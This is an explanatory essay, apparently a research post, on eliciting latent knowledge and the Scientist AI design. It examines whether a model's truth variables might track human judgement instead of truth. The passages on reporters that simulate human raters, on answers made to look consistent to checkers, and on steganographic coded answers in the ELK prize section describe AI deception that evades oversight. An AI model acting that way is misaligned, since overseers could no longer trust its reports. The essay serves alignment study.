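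In his talk on ELK, Bengio pointed out that language models already do something similar. In his slides for an earlier talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), he wrote that the expected improvement in generalization "would ride on" modern neural networks' ability to understand language. He added that, for claims that rarely or never appear as observations in the data, latent variables would provide more training signal than ordinary training on observed statements alone.

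The design gets a small part of this compositionality from the rules of probability. A query can combine statements using "not" and "and", and a consistent Predictor that gives rain a 30% chance must give "not rain" a 70% chance. But the network has to learn how words combine within a statement, for example how "fake" changes the meaning of "diamond".

Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will have *semantic coverage* of the kinds of statement that matter. It will then not confidently rule out the intended reading of a question unless the data justify it. If a question has two plausible readings, the Predictor's probability should reflect both. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption partly by citing the abilities of existing language models, but they acknowledge that skill with language does not guarantee that a truth latent refers to the right thing.

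A language model can also understand a new sentence, and it uses that understanding to predict what a person would say next. Compositionality extends whatever meanings the model has already learned. A model that has learned that "safe" means safe can apply that meaning to a drug that nobody has tested yet, but one that has learned that it means "on sale" will make the same mistake about the new drug. The argument about new questions therefore depends on the argument about anchoring, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

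### What the authors prove and what they assume

Bengio and colleagues use "Theorem", "Proposition" and "Corollary" for results that they derive from their definitions and requirements. They use "Assumption", "Claim" and "Argument" for points that rest on evidence or on reasoning that they cannot yet fully formalize. The main steps towards an accurate Predictor are as follows.

| Step | Status | What it depends on |
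|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts play a central part in the best explanations (4.10) | Assumption | Informal arguments about causes and compression |
| The Predictor does not wrongly rule out the intended reading of a question (4.11) | Assumption | Semantic anchoring and the abilities of language models |
| The Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all queries in use (4.13) | Assumption | Enough training |
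| Confident answers that the posterior does not share become rare (4.14) | Proved | Assumption 4.13 |
| The Predictor comes to classify deducible statements as the ideal posterior would (4.16) | Proved | Enough informative data and computation |
| The Predictor is accurate overall (4.19) | Claim | Assumptions 4.11 and 4.13 |

Proposition 4.14 follows from Assumption 4.13. If the Predictor is confident and the posterior is not, their probabilities must differ by more than a certain margin. Under the assumption, differences that large become rare as training continues, so unjustified confidence becomes rare too.

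Both propositions are about how closely the Predictor matches the posterior, so neither shows that "x is true" has the intended meaning in the posterior. Bengio and colleagues cite Proposition 4.16 when they argue that the system can handle questions it has never seen, but the proof uses only convergence and informative data, which doesn't establish how sentences get their meanings. To establish that, they need Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11, which they call "empirical adequacy premises", meaning conditions that somebody has to check in a real system.

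In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio accepted that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in language, but he still expected honest answers to any question people ask in ordinary language. The July 2026 paper supports that expectation only if its assumptions about meaning hold.

To test Assumption 4.10, Bengio and colleagues suggest reading samples of the Explainer's statements and comparing the system's answers about a claim with its answers about who would make that claim. For Assumption 4.11, they suggest using pairs of questions that differ in one respect, such as "is the drug safe?" and "would the manufacturer say that the drug is safe?" They also suggest checking that paraphrases and translations get the same answer, that contradictory claims do not both get high probabilities, and that factual questions still work in subjects where the training data consist mostly of communication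 acts.

After Bengio's talk at an event run by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, someone asked him which part of the plan was most likely to prove difficult. He replied that a latent variable might come to mean something else. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen, but he could not completely rule it out. He proposed checking that the variables mean what they would mean to a normal language model.

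That check would probably catch a variable that had come to mean "on sale". But a normal language model learned its meanings from human text, so the check could miss a wrong meaning that fits human text as well as the right one does.

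## Could "x is true" come to mean "people would judge x true"?

A wrong meaning could fit human text as well as the right one only if it matched what people write on almost every subject. Human judgement comes close, because people mostly write what they judge to be true. A variable named "the drug is safe" could therefore come to mean "people would judge the drug safe", which would make it a *belief latent* instead of a truth latent. If the Scientist AI answered factual questions using belief latents, it would be a human simulator, even though nobody had trained it to imitate anyone.

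### Belief comes between the truth and the statement

What people say usually depends on the world only indirectly. An event leaves evidence, someone forms a belief from the evidence, and the belief leads that person to say something:

world → evidence → belief → statement

Suppose a guard at the SmartVault writes in the log that the diamond is safe. Once we know that the guard believes this, learning where the diamond is does not help us predict the entry. Statisticians say the belief *screens off* the truth from the statement.

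The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory, makes this general. Write T for the truth, B for the belief and R for the report. If T affects R only through B, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(B; R)

Here I(B; R) is the mutual information between belief and report, the average number of bits that knowing the belief saves when encoding the report. A chain of causes can lose information at each step but cannot add any, so the belief predicts the report at least as well as the truth does.

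To illustrate the difference, suppose that in each of 1,000 episodes, a guard decides whether the diamond is safe and writes a yes/no report. The guard judges correctly in 990 episodes, and misleading evidence fools the guard in the other 10. The report matches the guard's judgement 95% of the time and differs the rest of the time because of writing mistakes. Assume also that "yes" and "no" are equally common, that both kinds of error are equally likely in either direction, and that the errors are independent.

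A report then matches the truth with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1%. Encoding a report that matches a known variable with probability p takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average.

| Variable used to predict the report | Chance of a match | Bits per report | Bits for 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard's belief | 95% | 0.286 | 286 |
| The truth | 94.1% | 0.323 | 323 |

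The belief saves about 37 bits. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, ten episodes in which the guard was wrong are enough to give odds of about 137 billion to one.

The table treats the truth and the belief as known, but both are hidden during training, so the model has to infer its hidden variable from the reports. Suppose that twenty guards watch the same footage and reach the same judgement. In an episode where a perfect fake picture fools them, about nineteen will report that the diamond is safe and one will mistakenly report that it was stolen. If a model has a single hidden variable and treats each report as 95% reliable, encoding the twenty reports takes about 5.7 bits with the variable set to "safe" and about 82 bits with it set to "stolen", which is the truth. The reports therefore fit the guards' judgement better than the truth, whatever the developers named the variable.

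With the ten bad episodes removed, the two meanings of "x is true" would do equally well in training, so training still wouldn't favor the truth. The same happens with the SmartVault's two reporters when every label is correct.

### A good model can contain both variables

So far I have compared a model that has only the truth with one that has only the belief. Bengio and colleagues instead require the Explainer to include a latent variable for the truth, and allow it to add one for what the source believed (Requirement 4.6). In a model with both variables, the truth helps predict the belief, and the belief predicts the report. The 37-bit gap disappears because this model, like the belief-only one, predicts reports from beliefs.

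The truth is also useful in such a model because it connects the beliefs of different people. Suppose that guards, visitors and a jeweller each judge from separate evidence whether the diamond is in the vault, and that each group is wrong 1% of the time. Recording the three judgements separately takes three bits per episode. Recording the truth takes one bit, and each judgement then takes another 0.08 bits, for a total of about 1.24. Over 1,000 episodes, including the truth variable saves roughly 1,760 bits, compared with 37 in the first example.

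A person's statements can also contain more information than they notice. A guard might log that the camera flickered at 2:14 and, an hour later, that the diamond is safe. A thief tampering with the camera would explain the flicker, while the guard's belief about the diamond would not. A model that read many such logs might infer a theft that no guard had suspected. This is a good reason to expect, as in Assumption 4.10, that a strong model will represent what happened as well as what people thought had happened.

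The saving depends on the three groups making their mistakes independently. If one fake picture fools all of them, the picture best explains their shared judgements. Knowing where the diamond really was doesn't help predict those judgements, just as it didn't help predict the first guard's log entry. The model may still represent the theft because of other evidence, such as the flicker, but it doesn't need to do so to predict the judgements.

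### Which variable does a factual question reach?

Suppose the model has one variable for where the diamond is and another for what people would judge. Someone asks whether the diamond is safe, wording it as a question of fact. To answer, the model must have learned to connect that question with one of the two variables. With the SmartVault numbers, the answer is about 2% if that variable is the diamond's location and about 99.5% if it is people's judgement, and each figure is the correct probability for its variable.

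The network has to learn this connection from how people use sentences. People say "the diamond is safe" when they judge that it is, even if they are wrong. They don't say it when the diamond is safe but they think a thief has taken it. Their use of the sentence therefore matches their judgement better than the truth, even though the sentence is about the diamond.

However, human text contains a lot of evidence that truth and judgement are different. One example is the sentence "Everyone thought the diamond was safe, but a thief had already taken it." If "the diamond was safe" meant "everyone judged that the diamond was safe", the sentence would contradict itself. News corrections, confessions and detective stories are full of sentences like this. A model that took "x is true" to mean "people currently judge x true" would predict them badly, so training should rule out that meaning.

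"x is true" could instead come to mean "people would judge x true after seeing all the evidence that ever reaches them," which is harder to rule out. Whoever wrote the sentence about the theft already knew about it, so this final judgement agreed with the truth. The judgement and the truth differ only when people never find out, and nobody can knowingly write a correct report of a theft that no one ever discovers. Novels do describe undiscovered thefts, which should help a model learn the concept, but they don't show which real diamonds are missing.

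### What the training objective settles

The training objective J is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior P_n on every query. This gives a question the right meaning only if the question already has that meaning in P_n. If the prior and the data together connect "the diamond is safe" with people's final judgement, P_n is itself a human simulator. When P_n's answer is 99.5%, a direct reporter that answers 2% has a loss, so training would push it towards the human verdict. More computing power would only make the Predictor a better simulator.

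The proposal's guarantee of epistemic caution would not expose the problem either. Under that guarantee, the Predictor will rarely be confident when P_n is not, but here both are confident. Such a Predictor could even be honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because it matches the posterior.

In the mathematics, each variable equals 1 when the statement that names it is true. A reader can use this definition to interpret the variable, but the network receives only the names, the records and the training signal, so it has to learn the interpretation.

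More data might help, but it can't distinguish between causal models that agree about every *observable* variable, meaning every variable that could appear in the records or that someone could in principle deduce from them. Requirement 3.16 says only that, as the dataset grows, it should reveal everything about the causal model that observable variables could reveal. Suppose two models agree about all of these variables, but "the diamond is safe" depends on the diamond's actual state in one and on people's final judgement in the other. They disagree only about thefts that leave no observable sign that the judgement is wrong. Both models give the data the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at their prior value, however large the dataset.

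An exact posterior would at least keep both models and average their answers:

P_n(safe) = w × 0.02 + (1 − w) × 0.995

Here w is the weight on the intended meaning. If the prior gives the two meanings equal weight, the answer is about 51%, from which the user could tell that something is unclear. If the prior favors the judgement meaning by ten bits, the answer is 99.4%, almost the same as the guard's.

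This averaging is an advantage over the original ELK setup, in which training produces one reporter that may have learned the wrong meaning. It is also what Bengio and colleagues want from semantic coverage. But it works only if the intended meaning keeps a substantial share of the probability. Assumption 4.11 is that it will. Under a prior based on description length, whether it does depends on how many bits each meaning takes to specify.

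In his talk, Bengio described a worst case that sounds much like a human simulator. An AI might reveal only the truths that humans would say can be deduced, and withhold others it could work out. He considered this acceptable because the AI's confident answers would still be right. That is plausible for deductions, since the conclusion of a valid deduction from true premises is true whoever makes it. But a guard who sees a perfect fake picture and concludes that the diamond is safe has made a reasonable but wrong inference, not a deduction, and a simulator would repeat it with confidence.

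For uncertain matters such as future harm, Bengio suggested asking whether the posterior probability lies in a certain range, a question that has a definite answer. This doesn't help if the posterior is really the probability that people would judge the statement true. The AI could then correctly answer that the posterior probability of "the diamond is safe" is above 99% even though the diamond is gone.

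### How much do names and anchoring help?

Requirement 4.6 prevents one mistake, treating "x is true" as if it meant "somebody said x". Bengio and colleagues say that it makes the model represent a claim's truth separately, but that other constraints give this representation its meaning. A latent for what people in general believe would also be separate from what any one source said. A model with such a latent could reject the Flat Earth Society's claims, and it could conclude that a manufacturer was lying about a drug because well-informed people would conclude the same. Comparing its answers to "is the drug safe?" and "would the manufacturer say that the drug is safe?" would therefore not reveal that the model was representing human judgement instead of truth.

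Semantic anchoring has to do the rest of the work. It is a strong argument against meanings such as "the drug is on sale", which fit badly with many related records. Human judgement fits most of them well:

| Constraint on the variable | Does it hold for human judgement? |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases and translations get the same answer | Nearly always |
| A claim and its opposite are not both true | Usually |
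| Obvious consequences of a true claim are also true | Usually |
| Consequences that take a long proof are also true | Often not |
| The answer agrees with measurements that people have seen | Usually |
| The answer is right when a deception fools everyone | No |

Actual human judgement breaks some of these constraints. People can accept a set of axioms but reject a theorem that follows from them, and psychologists have found that they sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. A latent that reproduced these mistakes would violate the rules of probability, so training for consistency should discourage such a latent.

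Training for consistency would not discourage a latent that stood for what a careful person would conclude from the evidence available to people. The guard's 99.5% came from Bayes' rule, the guard's probabilities for "safe", "taken in plain view" and "taken, with a faked picture" add up to 1, and every conclusion that follows from them is consistent with the rest. The same is true of any set of answers derived from one body of evidence by the rules of probability. Training for consistency can therefore correct poor reasoning, but it cannot show whether the answers use all of the model's evidence or only the part that people can see.

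Anchoring does make it difficult for one sentence to change its meaning alone. If "the diamond is safe" came to refer to human judgement while "a robot arm dropped the diamond into a bag" still referred to the world, the model would sometimes give both a high probability, and training would penalize the conflict. Avoiding the conflict would require the sentences about the arm, the bag and the rest of the theft to change too. That would be unlikely if each sentence needed its own rule, but "what people would judge" is one rule that can apply to all of them.

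The objection is strongest when the data consist only of statements. The Scientist AI would also have some verified facts, and a verified measurement that contradicts human judgement would be evidence against interpreting "x is true" as "people would judge x true".

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a change of meaning would usually be harmless. They say it becomes dangerous only if the resulting mistakes combine to allow a particular harm, and they expect Predictors with such mistakes to be rare among those with a similar training loss. This argument is reasonable for random changes, but a human simulator's mistakes aren't random, because it always reports what people would judge true and so is wrong in the same direction about every plan that would fool them.

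Bengio and colleagues also define the Predictor's mistakes as differences from P_n. If P_n is a human simulator, a Predictor that matches it makes no mistakes by this measure. Their definition of a dangerous Predictor uses P_n's probability of harm. But "harm occurred" could come to mean "people would judge that harm occurred", and the definition would then miss harm that nobody could detect. They acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether P_n recognizes the hazards that matter.

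They locate the unsolved part of ELK elsewhere, in beliefs that the network cannot put into words. A belief latent would be a problem even if the network could put everything into words, because its words would refer to the wrong things.

### An honest answer with the wrong dictionary

A sentence is true or false only under an *interpretation*, which specifies what its words refer to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, even if the sentences are false about the real world. Truth under *some* interpretation, which is one form of what logicians call model-theoretic truth, therefore requires only consistency. The interpretation that matters is the one people intend.

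Suppose the SmartVault's reporter interprets "diamond" as a diamond-shaped patch in the predicted picture, "pedestal" as another patch, and "on" as "directly above in the picture". When the camera shows a perfect fake, the sentence "the diamond is on the pedestal" is true under this interpretation. The reporter could therefore translate the predictor's beliefs honestly and still give the same answer as the human simulator.

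Critics have used this argument against the reporter in the original ELK problem, which learns from human answers. Training rewards the reporter for agreeing with those answers, so it favors whatever interpretation makes them true, even the wrong ones. To fix this, the critics prefer to study the network's internal structure and track how its concepts develop during training. They also argue that a reporter rewarded for the truth would do science itself instead of translating what the predictor believes. The Scientist AI comes close to such a reporter, since its Predictor both learns about the world and answers the questions.

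The argument has less force against the 2026 design. If a guard wrongly calls the diamond safe, the data record that the guard said so, which is true wherever the diamond is. The model can explain this record by the guard's mistake, without reinterpreting "diamond" to make the guard right. An interpretation with a separate exception for each human mistake would also need a long specification. These are good replies to the general claim that training will produce whatever interpretation fits the human answers. But they don't rule out an interpretation in which every sentence refers to what people would judge, because that interpretation needs no list of exceptions.

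### Does the proposal avoid ELK?

Critics in online discussions raised similar objections to Bengio's 2024 proposal, in which an AI would keep many hypotheses and reject any action that a plausible one predicted would cause major harm. They argued that the developers would first have to know whether a hypothesis predicted harm. If the hypothesis was a complicated program, finding this out would be an ELK problem, so the proposal would still require solving ELK.

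One critic asked what information could distinguish a model that is confident a plan is safe, and is right for reasons people don't understand, from a model that is just as confident when the plan is dangerous. Bayesian methods alone don't supply this information. Another critic expected a Bayesian posterior to do little better in practice than training several networks from different random starting points and comparing their answers.

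Others defended the proposal by saying that the AI could consider several definitions of harm as well as several hypotheses about the world. These definitions might include both the right one and "a person would think that this is harmful", and the AI could block a plan if it expected harm under either. The critics answered that the definitions would probably also include "anything that people don't understand is harmful." An AI that took this definition seriously would block many of the plans people most needed its help with, but an AI that ignored improbable definitions might ignore the right one.

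The 2026 paper answers part of this. The 2024 proposal did not require a hypothesis to have parts with readable names, whereas the newer design names its variables with sentences and includes a truth latent for each claim. This also helps with one reader's doubt about whether the hidden variables in the February 2025 paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would correspond to anything people could understand. Some of the 2024 critics worried that a Bayesian model might also scheme, and the newer design tries to prevent this by never rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. But even without scheming, "x is true" can come to mean "people would judge x true" in a model because that meaning fits the data.

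Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on semantic anchoring to separate true answers from convincing ones. One critic had asked for a demonstration on hard cases, in which people would use a model they could understand to make much better predictions. LawZero has not reported one for the Scientist AI. Anchoring is a good reason to expect "x is true" to keep its intended meaning for claims that people can eventually check. But if people would stay fooled about a claim, statements alone may fit "x is true" and "people would judge x true" equally well. Which meaning the AI learns then depends on which is simpler under the prior or the training process.

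## Which is cheaper to learn, the reporter or the simulator?

When a direct reporter and a human simulator give the same answers throughout training, training can favor one only through a difference in the resources they need. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers training strategies that are *indifferent* between equally capable systems, meaning that the strategy might produce any of them. A strategy that also penalizes size or computing time is not indifferent, and it could find the direct reporter if the direct reporter always needed less of the penalized resource. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues try five ways to give the direct reporter this advantage and describe a counterexample to each.

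*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers how easy the reporter and the simulator are to learn because better labels would probably not be enough in the worst case. For example, a trusted person could operate the SmartVault, tamper with the camera on purpose and label the result. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, the operator might exploit flaw 9 while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. The operator would then label the result correctly when the observer would not. But a simulator that checked all hundred flaws would match the operator's labels too, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor. A penalty therefore has to favour the reporter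 over a simulator of the best judgement that people and their assistants can reach with limited resources.

### Ontology mismatch

An *ontology* is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. In an *ontology mismatch*, the model's concepts do not correspond to human ones, so a direct reporter has to translate between them. A human simulator does not need to translate, because it works only from what people can see.

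Christiano's post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* sets out what each of them has to specify. The simulator needs P, the human's prior over possible courses of events, and O, which gives what a person would observe in each. The direct reporter needs c, a map from the AI's courses of events to the human's:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here P′, O′ and s′ are the AI's versions of the prior, the observations and the course of events. P and O describe how a human pictures the world, so their size does not depend on the AI. But c can grow with the AI's model, because it has to cover whatever concepts that model uses.

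Christiano and colleagues illustrate how the translation can grow with a predictor that represents the world as low-level physics and a question about how many people are in a room. The translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move from rigid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. If a model of the human takes a million bits and each such layer adds 200,000 bits to the translation, translating takes fewer bits than simulating for up to four layers and more from the sixth. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and that the number of layers in physics is limited. A predictor might also use concepts more abstract than human ones, such as principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a network's internal steps do not correspond to anything a person would recognize as a concept.

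A translation has to do more than match words. Suppose the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people asking questions believe that bad air, or "miasma", does. If ten guests catch flu at a party, a good translation would let the AI say there was miasma, because the word refers to whatever really causes such outbreaks. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should not say there was miasma, even though people might infer it from the symptoms.

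We don't know how often translation would be harder to learn than simulation. Christiano argues that people may have arrived at their picture of the world by looking for a simple one that predicts well, which would give P and O a short description, and that there is no similar reason to expect a short c. But he also says that this argument does not feel very solid and that c might turn out to be simple. Friedl and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that the AI and the developers share the same variables. They note that without this assumption it is hard even to define an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

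### Five penalties and their counterexamples

The simplest proposal is to penalize complexity, such as by stopping training early or keeping the network's weights small. A simulator has to contain the human's concepts and all the relationships between them, whereas a direct reporter only has to encode how each concept appears in the predictor. Developers could increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The direct reporter would then need to translate only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of the human's model. The proposal can fail when the ontology mismatch is severe, because translating even one concept from a large enough predictor could take more bits than the whole model of the human.

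A penalty on computing time looks more promising. To answer a question, a simulator has to reason through the human's model, while a direct reporter can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on a large fraction of them, reading them might take longer than the simulator's reasoning, as long as the training questions are not too hard. Questions that are too hard for any simulator, such as what an encrypted message says, would probably be too hard for the direct reporter as well. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the one about complexity, and leave open whether a clever set of questions could be hard for the simulator and easy for the direct reporter.

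The third penalty is for relying on *downstream* variables, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the picture later rips. A predictor that works through events in order will compute the theft before the rip. When asked whether the diamond is still there, a direct reporter can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether people will see the rip. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for both its own computation and all the computation behind the variables it reads.

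This fails if the thief first makes sure that the camera will always show a diamond and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as the predictor has computed *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so would often finish sooner than an honest one. But it would also answer "yes" when a theft fools people, and those are the thefts that matter.

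The next idea is to penalize reporters in proportion to the logarithm of the number of predictors they work with. A direct reporter might find the diamond by checking whether one particular predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense with any other predictor. A simulator reads only the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that produces one. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if not. It would have to store a description of that predictor, but the description might be short. A few physical laws can govern an enormous number of atoms, so a predictor with a short description can still take a lot of computation to run and be hard to translate.

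The last penalty is for inconsistency between answers about different scenes. In two almost identical thefts, the tampering might be visible in one and not in the other. A simulator would report tampering only where it is visible, and a person comparing the two answers might become suspicious. If developers choose the scenes to compare at random, a dishonest reporter has to prepare for a vast number of possible comparisons, and answering honestly might take less work. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to give whatever answers look consistent to people. The work this takes depends mainly on the checks people can apply, not on the size of the predictor. They expect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth, though they call their argument "very far from watertight".

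Most of these counterexamples rely on there being a limit to how hard it is to simulate a human, but no limit to how hard it is to translate from an arbitrary predictor. That is enough to reject a penalty under ARC's worst-case rules, but it does not show how often the simulator would be easier to learn in practice. Christiano and colleagues thought several of the penalties, or combinations of them, were worth pursuing, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

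### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning entry in the center's early 2022 contest to work even if the ontology mismatch was arbitrarily severe, simulating the human was easy, and the predictor could predict what people would believe before it could predict what was true. The entry also had to work when some thefts left nothing that any later experiment could detect.

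Besides the 32 prizes, ARC gave 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, according to its account of the results. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC grouped about 90% of the 197 entries into families and was surprised by how many people had independently reached ideas it had already considered.

The most popular winning idea, which ARC credited to sixteen people or teams, was to reward the reporter for giving answers that help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A simulator's answers should be of little help because they contain only what people could have inferred from the video, while a direct reporter's answers contain facts that the video does not show.

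This works only if the answers have their ordinary meaning. A reporter could instead hide other information in them, which is called *steganography*. It might do this through its choice of words, or by using "yes" and "no" as a code when it answers questions that people cannot answer themselves. Suppose there are forty such questions, and the true answer to each has a 90% chance of being "no". Forty honest answers then carry about 19 bits of information on average, while forty answers used as a code can carry 40. Rewarding useful answers could therefore favor coded answers over true ones.

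Many entrants tried to prevent this by removing variations in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter could still encode the message in the details of a false scene that was consistent with everything people could see. Those details might include what is happening on the far side of the moon, or even whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently in general. It awarded these entries prizes because it regarded the counterexample as a substantial extra assumption.

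The other main families try to exploit other differences between the two reporters. The first two in this table received honorable mentions, and the rest won prizes.

| Proposal | Why it might favor a direct reporter | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake | The reporter uses the internal state as a random number to pick a scene that fits the video |
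| Penalize reporters that would help to predict people | A simulator contains a model of people | A scrambled simulator gives the same answers but is too hard to adapt |
| Require similar answers about similar situations | As a thief raises a fake screen faster and faster, a simulator's answer suddenly flips | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
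| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | A direct reporter can do without the predicted video | It may take fewer variables to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state and discard what reveals human beliefs | A simulator loses the information it needs | The most compact summary may itself come from simulating a human |
| Change one answer by editing the predictor's state, then check the other answers | A direct reporter's other answers should change in a sensible way | The reporter treats the edit as a coded instruction and makes up suitable answers |
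| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it | The predictor adds a new way of predicting, for which a simulator is cheaper |
| Let the predictor hand work to an AI that reasons as people do | The other AI can help only if it gets accurate information | The predictor invents a scene that makes the other AI do some unrelated calculation |

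Proposals to add sensors did not change the comparison much either. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers showing footage from some cameras to the human raters but not to the AI. A simulator could learn to predict the hidden footage too, and this need not be much harder than predicting the footage from one camera.

Some of these failures would be only partial, so a trained system might report its own beliefs about some subjects and human judgement about others. ARC expected that the best way to compress a predictor's state would in practice resemble honest translation in some places and human simulation in others. Training a series of reporters could also produce a mixture, in which the system translates knowledge it holds in one form and simulates people where it holds knowledge in another.

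### When the model of the human comes free

The penalties on complexity and time assume that a simulator must add a model of the human to what the AI already has. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) argues that this may not be necessary, because an AI that predicts events in a world full of people must already model those people, including the ones who write its training labels. To simulate the labelers, it only needs to find the part of its world model that represents what they would write. A direct reporter still has to learn how ordinary language corresponds to the rest of the world model.

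Christiano gives an example with invented numbers. The world model takes a trillion bits, the link to human answers takes 1,000 more, and the link to honest answers takes 10,000. The difference of 9,000 bits is tiny compared with the world model, but under a prior that halves the probability with each additional bit, it makes the simulator about 10²⁷⁰⁹ times as likely as the reporter.

He proposes to recover those bits by making the honest link help to specify the model of the people. Write N for the trillion bits of the world model. The calculation goes as follows:

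1. Specify half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions, and both links. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the other half, including the people, but accept only versions in which both links give the same answers on a set of carefully checked questions.
3. If only one in 2^10,000 of the possible models of people would use language correctly, this requirement saves 10,000 bits. The second half then takes N/2 − 10,000 bits.

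The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator. In effect, the AI learns what the words mean once and uses this both to answer honestly and to predict how people talk. Christiano acknowledges that this is only a tie, and suggests breaking it by adding questions that an ordinary rater would get wrong, with answers from a more careful process. The direct reporter should then take fewer bits than a simulator of the careful process, given what he calls a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions".

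A collaborator's follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, found numerous problems with the proposal and ways to fix some of them. Christiano concluded in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that the proposal did not seem to handle ontology mismatch. If the AI's concepts differ from human ones, specifying the direct reporter takes bits for the map c as well as for the meanings of words, and requiring both links to agree may not save enough bits to offset those needed for c.

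### Do capable learners end up with human-like concepts?

Translation would be cheap if any system that predicts the world well tended to develop roughly the concepts that people use. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have given conditions under which two learners must share a concept. They call a hidden variable a *natural latent* if it has two properties:

- **Mediation:** given the variable, separate observations tell you nothing more about one another.
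- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from any one of the observations.

Suppose a front camera, a side camera and a scale under the pedestal all show clearly whether the diamond is there, and their remaining errors are unrelated. The diamond's presence is then approximately a natural latent, because it explains why the three instruments agree and any one of them is enough to reveal it.

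The main theorem has a short proof. Let M be one learner's variable and R another's, and suppose both learners make the same predictions about two observations. M mediates between the observations, which means they are independent given M. R can be determined from either observation alone. If M left R uncertain, the first observation would therefore provide information about the second even given M, which contradicts their independence. So M determines R. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other, so the two learners have the same concept even if they store it differently.

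This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have something equivalent to "diamond" or "pedestal". It is less help in judging how hard the reporter is to learn, because the theorem shows that R is some function of M, but not that the function is short or quick to compute. It also doesn't show that every human concept is a natural latent. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues observed that researchers could recognize some of the computations inside large language models, but not many others. They thought it possible that these models mostly used human concepts that nobody had yet located, or that some of their thinking was quite alien.

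Natural latents do not always favor the truth either. Suppose twenty guards watch the same footage and write separate reports. Any ten reports are usually enough to work out what the guards concluded, and given that conclusion, the remaining differences between the reports are unrelated mistakes. The guards' shared judgement is therefore close to a natural latent of their reports, while a perfectly hidden theft is not, because none of the reports reveals it. A learner that had only these reports would be more likely to form the concept of what the guards think than of where the diamond is.

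### What is left to pay for in a Scientist AI

In latent-truth inference, the simulator's most expensive component comes with the job. A Scientist AI has to explain why people say what they say, so it needs a detailed model of how people form beliefs. It would need this model even if it always answered factual questions honestly. If facts about the world help to explain statements, as Bengio and colleagues expect, the system needs the truth latents as well. The two totals are then nearly the same:

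direct reporter = world + people + link from question to fact

human simulator = world + people + link from question to judgement

Only the last terms differ. A small difference would be enough, because under the description-length prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest, a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about 1,000 to one. This prior depends on a program's length, not its running time, so ARC's arguments about speed do not apply to the exact posterior. They may still apply to the neural network that approximates the posterior, because the network has limited computing power.

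The design gives the direct reporter some advantages that it lacks in the SmartVault, one of which comes from the structure of language. The sentence "people judge that the diamond is safe" contains the sentence "the diamond is safe", so a model can use the meaning of the shorter sentence to interpret the longer one. A simulator has to treat the two sentences as equivalent when the shorter one is a factual question, but not when it is part of "the guard wrongly believed that the diamond was safe", so it needs an extra rule. Bengio and colleagues' argument for a shared representation of each claim relies on the same kind of reuse, as does Christiano's plan to learn the meanings of words once and use them twice.

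A simulator also needs someone to simulate. The SmartVault has one group of raters, whose verdicts are the training labels. The Scientist AI's records come from a huge number of sources who disagree and have seen different evidence, so a simulator would need a rule for deciding whose judgement counts. The rule could be short, for example "what well-informed people would conclude in the end", but it would still take some bits that a reporter of the truth doesn't need.

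The simulator's main advantage is that the facts may be harder to link to a statement than people's judgements are. To predict human sentences, the model of people has to represent beliefs in human concepts. The rest of the world model can use other concepts if they predict better. Every variable in one of Bengio and colleagues' causal models has a statement as its name, but that statement can be in mathematics or computer code, so a variable can still stand for a concept that no person could understand. Linking "the diamond is safe" to the facts might then require a long translation, whereas linking it to people's judgement would not.

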